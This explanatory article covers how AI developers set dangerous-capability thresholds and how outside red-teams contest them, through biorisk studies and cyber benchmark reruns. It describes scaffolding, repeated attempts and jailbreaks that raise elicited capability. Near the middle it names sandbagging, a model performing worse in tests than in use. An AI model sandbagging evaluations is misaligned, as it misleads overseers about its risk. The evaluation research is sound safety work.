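# When red-team findings contradict an AI model's safety classification

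## How developers classify dangerous capabilities, and what red-teaming adds

Companies that train the most capable AI models test each new one for abilities that could help someone cause a catastrophe, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into well-defended computer networks. Based on those tests, the company assigns the model a risk level in each domain, called its safety classification. The company uses this classification to determine whether it may release the model, what limits to place on users, and how to protect the model's weights (the trained parameters, which a thief could run without any limits).

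Outside security firms, government institutes and academic groups test the same models through red-teaming, which is open-ended testing in which people or programs try to make a model do something dangerous. Some of these groups have got a model to do things that its developer's tests suggested it could not do, while others have wrongly claimed to have done so. Telling these cases apart requires knowing how developers classify models and what a test result can prove.

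Anthropic published the first policy for classifying dangerous capabilities in September 2023. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research center GovAI, eleven other companies have since adopted similar policies, which have served as a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the European Union. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared twelve of these policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The first shared element it lists is capability thresholds, which are written descriptions of what a model must be able to do to count as a severe risk.

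### From threat model to system card

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is a useful example because several of the best-documented disputes concern OpenAI's models. Its procedure starts with a threat model, which describes who might use an AI system to do severe harm and how. Severe harm means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI tracks a domain only if the harm is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do without advanced AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Version 2 of the framework, from April 2025, tracks three domains: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning a model that speeds up AI research itself.

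OpenAI sets two capability thresholds for each domain, High and, above it, Critical. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to people with basic technical training who want to create a known threat. "Counterfactual" means compared with what the same people could do with the tools of 2021. The usual term for this difference is uplift, meaning how much better people do at a harmful task with the model than with other resources such as web search.

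Companies can't directly test whether a model has crossed a danger threshold, because that would mean building a weapon or committing a crime, so they use proxy tests. In biology, these include questions on each stage of making a weapon, including laboratory troubleshooting. In cybersecurity, a common proxy is the capture-the-flag (CTF) task, a hacking exercise in which the model proves success by retrieving a hidden string. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) gives OpenAI's figures for one such exercise: GPT-5 scored 27% in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% three months later. To use such scores in classification, OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" for its automated tests beforehand, which define what score would suggest that a model has reached the High level. It can also conduct slower "deep dives", which include expert red-teaming,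 laboratory studies and third-party assessments.

Red teams most often attack what the company infers from a low score. The reasoning is roughly that any model with the dangerous capability could also pass these exercises, and this model failed them even with as much help as possible, so it lacks the capability. A test used this way is called a rule-out test. OpenAI's framework explicitly permits the inference. If the automated scores stay under their indicative thresholds, the company's reviewers may conclude that the model lacks High or Critical capability and recommend no further action. That conclusion is only as reliable as the assumptions that a dangerous model would pass the exercises and that the tested model really did get as much help as possible.

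A high score on capture-the-flag (CTF) tasks does not show that a model can attack a live network. CTF tasks are self-contained and have a solution, and a model that does very well on them can still make no progress against a live network that people are monitoring.

The reviewers are the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders from different departments. They receive the test results in a Capabilities Report and can find that the model has or has not crossed a threshold, or ask for a deep dive. OpenAI describes the finding as a "holistic judgment" on all the evidence, so no test score settles the matter automatically. Leadership can accept or reject the group's recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees those decisions. External experts may supply evidence, but the company makes the decision. The public usually learns of it from the system card, which the developer publishes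 with the model to describe the tests and the reasons for release.

### The High and Critical thresholds in cybersecurity

Most of the recent disputes are about hacking, so the exact wording of the cybersecurity threshold matters. A model is High in cybersecurity if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". The word "including" then introduces two ways to do this: "automating end-to-end cyber operations against reasonably hardened targets" (those configured to resist attack) and automating "the discovery and exploitation of operationally relevant vulnerabilities". Strictly, these are examples, so a model might qualify in some other way.

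A model is classified as Critical if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that the model, equipped with tools, can find and write "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" against "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human intervention. A zero-day exploit is code that takes advantage of a software vulnerability unknown to the software's maker. The second condition is that the model, given only a general goal, can plan and carry out "novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" from start to finish.

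OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says that High capability could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and that Critical capability could open unprecedented ones. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, while a Critical model needs them during development. Version 2 of the framework also commits the company to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

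These sentences leave open how many systems count as "many" and whether a fully updated office network is "reasonably hardened." If a red team showed that a model, working alone, had found one serious zero-day in one well-defended browser, the result would be remarkable and might well contradict the system card. But it would not by itself meet the first condition for Critical, which requires many systems and all levels of severity.

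OpenAI has placed a model at Critical once that it has announced, and the case gives some idea of the evidence it considers sufficient. In OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on September 1, the company reported that its model Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for vulnerabilities that are already public. Because Astra might have met the answers in its training data, OpenAI built a fresh set of 20 high-severity vulnerabilities disclosed between June and August 2026, all in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra did far better on these than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and along the way it discovered and used two zero-days. Experts then set it against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. In the browser it built a complete chain of exploits that ran commands on the host computer once someone opened a web page file.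 In the operating system it combined several flaws to raise an ordinary user to full administrator. OpenAI concluded from all of this together that Astra meets the threshold. It did not state which of the two conditions it thought Astra had met, although its summary of the finding follows the wording of the zero-day condition. (Three weeks earlier, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it had gone only so far as to write that it could not rule Critical out.)

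The wording may soon change. On August 18, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise the framework to cover training as well as deployment, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the rewriting had begun. OpenAI still applied the version 2 definition of Critical to Astra two weeks later.

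### How Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's policies differ

Anthropic has moved away from tying its thresholds to AI Safety Levels (ASLs), numbered tiers of safeguards that came into force when a model reached a given capability. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, in effect from July 8, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. In each report, it must set out its evidence about capabilities, its safeguards and the remaining risk, and explain why the benefits justify that risk. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is adequate. Anthropic says it made the change because it cannot specify far in advance which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. It concedes that, under this approach, one party's idea of a good risk assessment may be very different from another's.

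The policy still has a table of thresholds, with four rows: help with known chemical and biological weapons, help with novel ones, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research and development. Because no row covers cybersecurity, an outsider who shows that a Claude model can hack better than Anthropic reported may contradict a system card or a Risk Report, but can't show that the model crossed a cyber threshold.

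Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, April 17, 2026) stays closer to the older pattern. It has Critical Capability Levels for severe risks and adds Tracked Capability Levels for lesser but still significant ones. Cybersecurity has a single critical level, which a model reaches when it provides enough uplift "with high impact cyber attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale". The baseline for uplift is a world without generative AI. This definition depends on expected harm in the world, whereas OpenAI's depends on what the model can do. A hacking test cannot measure expected harm without a further chain of estimates.

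Google DeepMind also builds in a margin. The alert thresholds in its "early warning evaluations" are meant to be low enough that a model will reach one before it reaches the critical level, even if it improves between assessments. When a model reaches an alert threshold, the company analyzes how close the model is to the critical level. It may then apply safeguards, or it may move the threshold if it judges that the model is still far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable. If a model has reached a critical level, the company must write a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, before releasing it externally.

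### Elicitation, and why the number of attempts matters

A model's score depends on how hard someone tries to get a good one, which is a practical difficulty for all three developers. Elicitation means using prompts, tools, repeated attempts or further training to bring out a model's full ability.

Much of the work of testing a model for dangerous capabilities goes into the scaffold, the software that gives the model tools, memory and a way to plan and retry. A bare model given a hacking exercise writes one answer and stops, but in a scaffold it can run a command, read the error message, note what failed and try something else. How long it can continue depends on its token budget, the amount of text it may read and write in one attempt (a token is a word or a piece of one). A grader (a person, a program or another model) then decides whether the attempt succeeded. Two laboratories that use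 different scaffolds, token budgets or graders can get different scores from the same model.

OpenAI commits to testing with its most capable system settings, the best scaffolds available and a version of the model that almost never refuses, in order to approximate what a determined attacker could extract. It still treats the result of any single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". Google DeepMind similarly acknowledges that other actors may put much more effort into eliciting a capability than it put into assessing the risk, so its evaluations need to err on the side of caution. It makes an exception for AI research, because it thinks nobody is likely to try harder at that than Google does. The elicitation gap is the difference between what a test drew out of a model and what a more skilled or better-funded effort can draw out.

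Repeated attempts are the cheapest way to widen that gap, and the arithmetic is simple. Evaluators write pass@k for the probability that a model solves a task at least once in *k* attempts. If the chance of success on each attempt is *p*, and the attempts are independent, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

If a model solves a task in 5% of single attempts, the chance that it fails ten times in a row is 0.95^10, or about 0.60, so it solves the task at least once in about 40% of ten-attempt sets. With 100 attempts, the figure is above 99%. A developer that reports pass@1 could therefore describe the model as nearly useless at the task while a red team that reports pass@100 describes it as nearly certain to succeed, and both calculations would be correct.

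Attempts may not be independent, however. If the model fails because it lacks a particular fact, it will probably lack that fact on every attempt, so repetition adds little. Average scores can be ambiguous for a related reason. A score of 5% on 100 tasks might mean that the model has a 5% chance of solving each one, in which case ten attempts per task would raise the expected score to about 40%. It might also mean that the model always solves five tasks and never solves the other 95, in which case the score would stay at 5% after ten attempts. Telling these cases apart requires the results for each task.

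The realistic value of *k* depends on the threat. Someone attacking a copy of a program on their own computer can try a thousand times and see at once when an exploit works. In a live network, defenders may notice an intruder after one noisy failure. A novice growing a pathogen needs weeks and materials for each attempt, and may struggle to tell whether it worked.

### What one success proves, and what many failures do not

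If a model has written a working exploit once, it can write that exploit, even if its other 99 attempts failed. Failed attempts affect only how reliable or expensive the capability is.

A success can still turn out to be something other than it seemed. The solution may have been in the training data, which was OpenAI's worry about Astra's perfect score. A person may have supplied the difficult step, or the grader may have accepted an exploit that did not work. But these are specific doubts, and a second team can usually check them by rerunning the result. (In Astra's case the two zero-days are better evidence than the perfect score, since a model can hardly have memorized an exploit for a flaw that nobody had reported.)

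Failures are much weaker evidence. A model with the 5% success rate of the earlier example will fail ten times in a row 60% of the time, so an evaluator who stops at ten attempts will more often than not report that it cannot do the task. Evaluators can use a longer run of failures to calculate an upper limit on the success rate, but that limit applies only to the scaffold, token budget and prompts they tested. A different setup might still reveal the capability.

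A developer who classifies a model below a threshold is claiming that the model lacks a capability. One well-documented red-team success can be enough to break that argument, while a failed attempt only adds one more procedure that didn't work. But a red team that finds a flaw in the argument for a low rating may still be wrong about the classification. Establishing a higher rating is harder, because thresholds such as Critical concern what a model can do across many systems without help.

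### A capability is one finding, a bypassed safeguard another

Reports of red-teaming often conflate two largely unrelated results: that a model can do something dangerous, and that someone got past its safeguards. Safeguards are the refusals, classifiers (programs that screen requests and answers) and access limits that restrict use of a capability without removing it. A prompt or technique that gets past them is a jailbreak.

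Red-team findings bear on a model's classification only when they concern its capabilities, not its safeguards. OpenAI covers these separately in a Capabilities Report and a Safeguards Report, and did so for Astra. *Path to Astra* reports exploit results from a version with special access for security work, not from the default product. For safeguards, OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A successful jailbreak of Astra would count against the 91.5% figure and against OpenAI's judgment that the safeguards are sufficient for release. It would not contradict the classification, because OpenAI has already placed Astra at its highest level.

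A jailbreak also does not show how useful the answer was. If a tester tricks a model into writing about a dangerous pathogen and the text contains only textbook information, the safeguard has failed, but the answer may provide no uplift.

The findings do interact when the rating is low. OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that, until then, its confidence that its models were safe to deploy had come from the models' own limitations. Underrating a model matters more than the wording of its label because a model rated on that basis is protected mainly by its lack of dangerous capabilities, and there may be little else to prevent harm if the rating is wrong.

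Safeguards can also distort capability tests. A model that refuses half the questions in an exam on weapons will score low even if it knows the answers, so OpenAI uses a low-refusal version for its own tests. Outsiders working with the public product may not have such a version, so they do not always elicit more than the developer does. A red team's failure to find a capability may reflect the model's refusals.

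### Why two tests of one model can disagree

A red team may report more dangerous capabilities than the system card did for several reasons, and more than one can apply to the same case. The developer's elicitation may have been weak because it used too simple a scaffold, too few attempts or too small a token budget, or because the model performed worse in the test than it would in use, which evaluators call sandbagging. The tests may have been too narrow, so that the model failed the tasks included but would have succeeded at a dangerous one that was left out. The grading may have been faulty, with real successes marked as failures or cheating marked as success. The threshold may be so vague that both sides agree on what the model did but disagree on whether it meets the threshold. Or the red team may have claimed too much, by presenting a published vulnerability as new, leaving out hints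 a person gave, or reporting a jailbreak as a capability.

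## Biological weapons risk: low ratings, expert criticism and laboratory trials

In biology, the main dispute is whether a language model can help an amateur make a dangerous virus. Developers first used written exercises to assess this. Two critics writing for RAND, a US policy research institute, used transcripts of conversations, the nonprofit SecureBio used an exam, and a group in Massachusetts tested novices in a laboratory. Their results conflict, mostly because they measured different things.

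### What developers reported in 2024

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes an early exercise with 50 biologists who had PhDs and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. OpenAI randomly assigned people in each group to use either the internet alone or the internet plus GPT-4, then asked everyone to work through the stages of creating a biological threat on paper. On a ten-point scale, GPT-4 raised the experts' accuracy by an average of 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25. OpenAI called this "at most a mild uplift" and said the effect was too small to be conclusive.

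A red-team study by RAND (2024), published a week earlier, had similar results. It compared attack plans that people drafted with and without a language model. The models produced some troubling answers, but these generally mirrored information already on the internet. The participants used public versions of the models, so refusals hindered them. The researchers wanted a more sensitive test, with more models and people.

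OpenAI used a similar design to set its ratings. Until April 2025 its framework had four levels, Low, Medium, High and Critical, and OpenAI (2024) allowed the release only of models that scored Medium or below with safeguards in place. To rate GPT-4o, OpenAI had experts and novices answer questions about making a biological threat, randomly assigning them to use the internet, GPT-4o, or a research version of GPT-4o trained to answer directly. The gains were too small for a Medium rating, so OpenAI rated GPT-4o Low. Later in 2024 it rated its reasoning model o1 Medium because o1 could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat.

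That last rating left open whether the model can help a novice. *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear*, a blog post from autumn 2024 (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), points out that helping a trained expert plan does not answer this question. The post also mentions that most of the troubleshooting for one standard laboratory technique is already on YouTube, which matters later.

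### Brent and McKelvey's case against the low ratings

Brent and McKelvey (2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion from the 2024 studies in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, also published by RAND. They asked three models from 2024 (Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, OpenAI's GPT-4o and the newer version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet) to guide a user through recovering live poliovirus from synthetic DNA, and report that all three gave accurate instructions. They chose polio as a test case and think the result applies to other viruses. OpenAI had rated GPT-4o Low, but these two outside experts considered it capable of guiding someone to a live pathogen.

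In the first version of the paper, from June 2025, Brent and McKelvey argue that the developers' tests missed this partly because the benchmarks overlook how a model can help both people without expertise and people who already have some. But they mainly blame an assumption about laboratory work.

Developers assume that making a virus takes tacit knowledge, which is skill that people learn by doing and can't easily put into words. The philosopher Michael Polanyi made the idea famous in the study of science. If biology depends on tacit knowledge, even flawless text from a chatbot leaves the user unable to do the work, and a developer can discount much of the alarming text a model produces. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a blog post on the paper, explains how Brent and McKelvey dispute this assumption. By their definition, knowledge stops being tacit once someone has expressed it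 in words. They therefore divide laboratory skill into separate capabilities, which they call "elements of success", and ask whether a model could put the guidance for each one into words. These elements include obtaining materials as well as carrying out technical procedures. They conclude that models can describe these elements, so the barrier is much weaker than developers assume.

Brent and McKelvey's main historical example is Anders Breivik, the Norwegian ultranationalist who built a bomb in 2011. Breivik had no scientific training. He learned difficult chemistry from the internet and kept notes as he worked through problems that his instructions did not cover. They argue that this work was more complex than the manipulations that animal virology requires.

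Brent and McKelvey also report that models will help when the user offers a plausible legitimate reason for asking. This finding is about the models' safeguards, not their knowledge. They call for benchmarks built around the elements of success and for controls on who can use the most powerful models, though in the June version they acknowledge that it may be too late for better benchmarks to make a difference.

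### Objections to the critique

OpenAI's Low rating was a claim about the difference between people with GPT-4o and people with only the internet. Brent and McKelvey had no internet-only group, so their transcripts can't be used to measure that difference. A model may give perfect instructions that a patient person could have assembled from papers and videos.

This is a common gap in red-teaming. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, complain that exercises tend to stop as soon as harmful content appears, and rarely check what motivated people could manage with ordinary web search. (They do not discuss Brent and McKelvey.) They recommend at least three conditions: people working alone with conventional tools, the AI working alone, and people working with the AI. They measure uplift as a ratio,

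U = HAI / H,

where HAI is how well people do with the AI and H is how well they do without it. A value of 1 means that the AI adds nothing. If nobody can do the task unaided, H is zero and the ratio becomes infinite, which they treat as a warning that the AI has given people an entirely new ability. Their hypothetical example of this is, as it happens, a novice asking for help with making poliovirus. But to establish it in practice, someone would have to show that novices fail without the model and that at least some succeed with it. Brent and McKelvey's dialogues establish neither.

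The Breivik example is good evidence that a determined amateur can acquire difficult practical skills from written sources. But Breivik did it in 2011, with the internet and no language model. If virology is that learnable, then H is higher than people thought, and a model has less to add. Brent and McKelvey could reply that a model spares the next person much of the persistence that Breivik needed. That seems plausible, but it is a claim about uplift, and needs a comparison between people with and without a model.

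*Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, by Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefense scholar at George Mason University, raises a different objection, based on the history of weapons programs. It argues that analysts get around the tacit-knowledge problem by defining tacit knowledge too narrowly, as a set of tips that someone could write down. It does not name the RAND paper, but the description fits. Ouagrham-Gormley argues that some skill is unconscious, so even the person who has it cannot describe it, and that some belongs to a team and is lost when the team breaks up. In the main example, a facility in Kazakhstan received detailed protocols and samples from the Russian institute that had designed a Soviet anthrax weapon, but could not produce it until the original scientists came to work alongside the staff. Adapting the process to the new site then took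 three more years.

Brent and McKelvey's case is about recovering a live virus, but the Soviet case is about producing a weapon at industrial scale, so it is more relevant to the stages after someone has a pathogen. A second point in the article applies directly to novices: a person without basic knowledge of the field can't tell when a model's instructions are wrong.

Ho and Berg (2025) take a middle position in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, a review of eight AI companies' biology tests for the research group Epoch AI. They think skeptics may overstate the importance of hands-on skill, since expert virologists don't seem to treat it as much more important than other obstacles, such as access to a well-equipped laboratory. But they found that no developer's published tests measured hands-on skill, and concluded that settling the matter would probably take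 physical trials.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

In April 2025, before anyone had run a large physical trial, Jasper Götting and colleagues published a harder written test, the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which SecureBio developed with the Center for AI Safety. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025) describes it as 322 questions about practical laboratory problems, written with the help of 57 virologists. Many of the questions include an image. The writers drew on problems from their own experiments and tried to choose questions that a web search would not answer.

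Expert virologists averaged 22.1%, even with internet access and questions from their own specialties. Strict scoring helps explain the low average. In SecureBio's preferred format, each question has four to ten statements, and the test-taker gets credit only for selecting all the true statements and no false ones. Someone who judges each statement correctly 80% of the time, independently, would get a six-statement question right only about 26% of the time (0.8^6). Random guessing on a four-statement question would succeed one time in sixteen.

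GPT-4o outperformed 53% of the experts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 75%, o1 89% and OpenAI's o3 95%. GPT-4o, which OpenAI had rated Low, was therefore about as good as a typical virologist at this kind of troubleshooting, and o1, rated Medium, was considerably better.

According to AI Frontiers' commentary on these scores, making these skills widely available raises the risk by orders of magnitude, because a few hundred people have come out of the top virology programs while hundreds of millions use chatbots. That follows only if access to a model gives a user the model's skill. The VCT can't test this assumption because it compares models with people, and none of those people work with a model. It does have the human baseline that Brent and McKelvey lacked.

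Ho and Berg consider the VCT the most informative of the common public biology benchmarks because it aims to test practical knowledge that textbooks leave out. In their view, a poor score on such tests is a good sign that a model adds little risk, but a high score is ambiguous.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Until then, laboratory trials had been tiny. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a pilot that compared two groups of people with no biology laboratory experience, one with an AI system and the internet and the other with the internet alone. Its sample was far too small to support firm conclusions.

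Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which ran without safety classifiers. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory.

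Participants did five tasks that together model making a virus from a known genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as a stand-in. They learned to measure small volumes of liquid, grew cells, assembled DNA, produced the virus and measured genetic material. The researchers gave them goals but no protocols, and an inventory of supplies that included things they didn't need. Staff who judged the samples did not know which group each came from. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helped fund the study and had a seat on its advisory board, but had no authority over the design.

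The main outcome was whether a participant completed all three core tasks (growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus). In the AI group, 4 of 77 participants did (5.2%), compared with 5 of 76 in the internet group (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter and with AI more than doubling it.

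The secondary results suggest a small benefit from AI. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the internet group, a difference that just missed statistical significance (P = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a significant difference. The AI group also succeeded at this task about six days sooner. No other task showed a significant difference, but when Hong and colleagues divided the work into 22 steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

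The researchers also pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI raises success on a typical task of this kind by a factor of 1.42 (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62). This is probably the best single summary of the trial, although they chose the analysis after seeing that so few people had finished.

The trial found no significant difference, but it can't exclude a doubling of the odds of success. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. The actual rates were much lower, so the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend that a claim of safety rest on showing that the effect lies within limits chosen in advance, and they give a fivefold increase as an example of an effect worth worrying about. The trial is evidence against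 a fivefold effect for the people and models it tested.

### Why high scores and little uplift are compatible

Participants in the AI group could use o3, which had outscored 95% of virologists on the VCT, so the use of weaker models in the trial does not explain the gap between the exam and laboratory results.

Part of the explanation is that VCT questions come from virologists, who have already noticed what matters and described it in the right terms. A novice may not realize that the cells in a dish are dying, or know which details to mention. Hong and colleagues suspect that their participants lacked the knowledge to ask good follow-up questions or recognize a bad answer, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image. Participants who used the models more were not noticeably better at growing cells, so more use alone would probably not have helped.

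The models also often gave participants incorrect sequences and materials when participants had to choose DNA fragments and supplies for the assembly task. The AI group made its first requests for materials sooner than the internet group, but was no more likely to request the right ones. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes this problem of users who cannot check the advice they get.

A model could be a real help with one stage of a project and still barely affect how many people finish. Suppose a project requires someone to grow cells and then complete a second stage that only 10% of people manage. Raising success at the first stage from 55% to 69% raises overall success from 5.5% to 6.9%, or about one extra person in a group of 77.

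The results do not fully support either side of the argument about tacit knowledge. More than half of the internet group managed to grow cells, a task that skeptics of AI risk would expect to be a serious obstacle because it depends on sterile technique and on judging by eye whether cells are healthy. This surprised Hong and colleagues and supports Brent and McKelvey's view that amateurs can learn such things without a mentor. The models visibly fell short in working out sequences and choosing supplies, which is knowledge that people can write down, and later models may well improve fastest at these tasks. But both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, so watching someone do the work seems to convey something that text does not.

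Five people with almost no experience finished the core tasks using only the internet. However, the trial gave them a laboratory and supplies that an attacker would have to obtain. The tasks were also simplified, and participants never had to join them into one continuous process, so the result doesn't show how often amateurs could make a weapon. The trial may understate the effect of AI in another way. Because it paid people to take part, it can't show whether access to a model would lead more people to attempt such a project.

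### The ratings in 2026

By the time Hong and colleagues published, developers had already raised their ratings. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) record in the *International AI Safety Report* that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices. Anthropic did so with Claude Opus 4. OpenAI treats *ChatGPT agent* as High in biology, while acknowledging in its system card that it has no definitive evidence of such help. Brent and McKelvey had criticized developers for rating their 2024 models too low, but with the newer ratings developers were guarding against more capability than anyone had shown in a laboratory.

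OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), from July, continues this approach. OpenAI treats all three models in the GPT-5.6 family as High in biology, as a precaution, and says that further laboratory studies may change its conclusion. It ran four written tests relevant to the High threshold:

| Test | Indicative threshold, from experts' scores | Best GPT-5.6 score |
|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting, with images | 31% | 55.5% |
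| Finding errors in published protocols | 54% | 43.5% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, multiple choice | 80% | 84.1% |
| Finding errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 48.0% |

The first row uses 350 questions from SecureBio, with a threshold taken from the scores of 36 virologists. The 84.1% in the third row is an upper limit because OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer. For the earlier GPT-5.4, this adjustment raised the score from 65% to 83.8%. It is a sensible choice for a company trying not to underrate its model.

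Oddly, the models fell short only on published protocols, which should be the more familiar material. OpenAI thinks two of the tests the models passed may be saturated, meaning they no longer separate better models from worse ones. GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the three models, scored below every threshold OpenAI uses for Critical on three further tests, which involved designing biological molecules or predicting their behavior.

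SecureBio tested GPT-5.6 Sol before release with the biology filters off, including a version without guardrails. Its best configurations scored 53.5% on the VCT and 68.4% on a similar test about human pathogens. The model also recorded the highest scores to date on several expert-level benchmarks. Gains were smaller on longer tasks, where the model works independently. On one such task, reproducing biological AI models from scientific papers, the score rose from 82% for GPT-5.5 to 85%.

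Other developers now report these tests too, but their results are not always comparable. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) places Beam among the highest-scoring models on the VCT. That result covers only the 107 questions without images, of 279 in the version used, and the report describes the test as a measure of knowledge rather than of the ability to carry out misuse from start to finish.

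Overall, SecureBio judged that GPT-5.6 could give substantial uplift to some people, including laboratory experts with little computational experience, although the model had important weaknesses in judgment and communication. OpenAI's High threshold is about novices. Such laboratory experts would not have been eligible for Hong and colleagues' trial, which admitted nobody with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques.

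## GPT-5 and the XBOW hacking agent

Hacking tests are much easier to repeat than laboratory trials. An outside team can run the same tasks with a model in a different scaffold and see how the score changes. Two teams did this in 2024 and got much higher scores than the original testers. Something similar seemed to happen in August 2025. OpenAI rated GPT-5 below High in cybersecurity, and eight days later the security company XBOW reported that GPT-5 had roughly doubled its hacking agent's performance.

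### Two reruns in 2024

In early 2024, Meta released CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark that includes tests of whether models can find and exploit memory errors, flaws that let a carefully chosen input corrupt a program's memory. No model did well, and Meta's researchers concluded that the language models of the time were unlikely to disrupt cyberattack or defense.

Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's vulnerability research team Project Zero, thought the test was unrealistically hard. The model was given a program's source code and had to produce a single input that would break the program. It couldn't write out any reasoning, run the program or correct an input that almost worked. Human researchers find vulnerabilities by making a guess, testing it and revising it, which the test didn't allow.

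Project Naptime is a scaffold that gives a model a code browser, a debugger, a place to run Python scripts and a way to submit an answer for automatic checking. Each attempt could run to 16 steps. On the buffer overflow tests, where the model has to write past the end of a block of memory, GPT-4 Turbo had scored 0.05 out of 1 in Meta's paper. It scored 1.00 in Naptime, with ten attempts at each task.

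Glazunov and Brand also checked how much of the improvement came from repeated attempts. With Meta's original prompt, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.02 in one attempt and 0.20 in twenty. In Naptime it scored 0.71 in one attempt, so most of the gain came from the tools and the room to reason. The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo hardly benefited, scoring 0.21 in twenty attempts with Naptime and 0.19 without. Gemini 1.5 Flash's score rose from 0.26 to 0.72 when the researchers added one sentence to the prompt telling it to find and exploit a vulnerability.

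The other headline result, a rise from 0.24 to 0.76 on "advanced memory corruption" tests, is less impressive than it looks. The 0.24 was another model's score, the best in Meta's paper, while GPT-4 Turbo had scored 0.16. Glazunov and Brand had also added a tool that detects memory errors more reliably, and this alone doubled GPT-4 Turbo's single-attempt score to 0.32. They then found that many of the tasks contained an easy crash that Meta had not intended. After they removed it, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.55 in twenty attempts with Naptime and 0.32 without it, a gain less than half the size of the headline one.

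Later that year Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI capabilities, reran InterCode-CTF, a set of high-school-level CTF tasks that Google DeepMind had used to assess its own model, Gemini 1.0. Gemini had solved 24 of 81 tasks, just under 30%. *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (Turtayev, Petrov et al., 2024) reports that Palisade solved 81 of 85, or 95%.

The researchers changed a lot at once. Their agent could take 30 turns at a task and had five attempts. They installed missing programs that models had tried to use. They made the model issue commands in a fixed format, write a short thought before each action (a method called ReAct), and follow a plan from a stronger model, OpenAI's o1-preview. They used GPT-4o for everything else and never ran Gemini 1.0. The jump from 30% to 95% therefore can't measure what Google DeepMind missed in its own model.

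Palisade's own runs provide a better comparison. GPT-4o solved 26 of 85 tasks with the benchmark's original scaffold and one attempt per task. It solved 79 with the improved scaffold and five attempts per task, when it also did the planning.

Extra attempts explain only part of that. With ten attempts in the original scaffold, GPT-4o solved 43 tasks, about half. If it had had the same 31% chance on every task, ten independent attempts would have solved about 97% of them. A large share of the tasks were therefore nearly impossible for GPT-4o in that scaffold, however often it tried, and most of those became solvable when the scaffold improved.

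No single change was responsible for the improvement. When the researchers removed one change at a time from the final agent, it solved between two and eight fewer tasks, with the largest drop coming from the removal of the fixed format for commands. Replacing GPT-4o with its smaller version led to a drop of ten. The researchers also suspected that GPT-4o had seen some of the tasks in training. When they told the agent to submit answers without doing the work, it got nine right, although seven of these were probably easy enough to solve in a turn or two. Memorization may account for some of the 95% score, but it can hardly explain a rise from 26 tasks to 79 with the same model.

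### OpenAI's tests of GPT-5

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (August 7, 2025) places the GPT-5 models below High in cybersecurity. OpenAI based this classification on two tests of its own and one by an outside company. Unless another version is named, the results below are for gpt-5-thinking, the main version that reasons before it answers.

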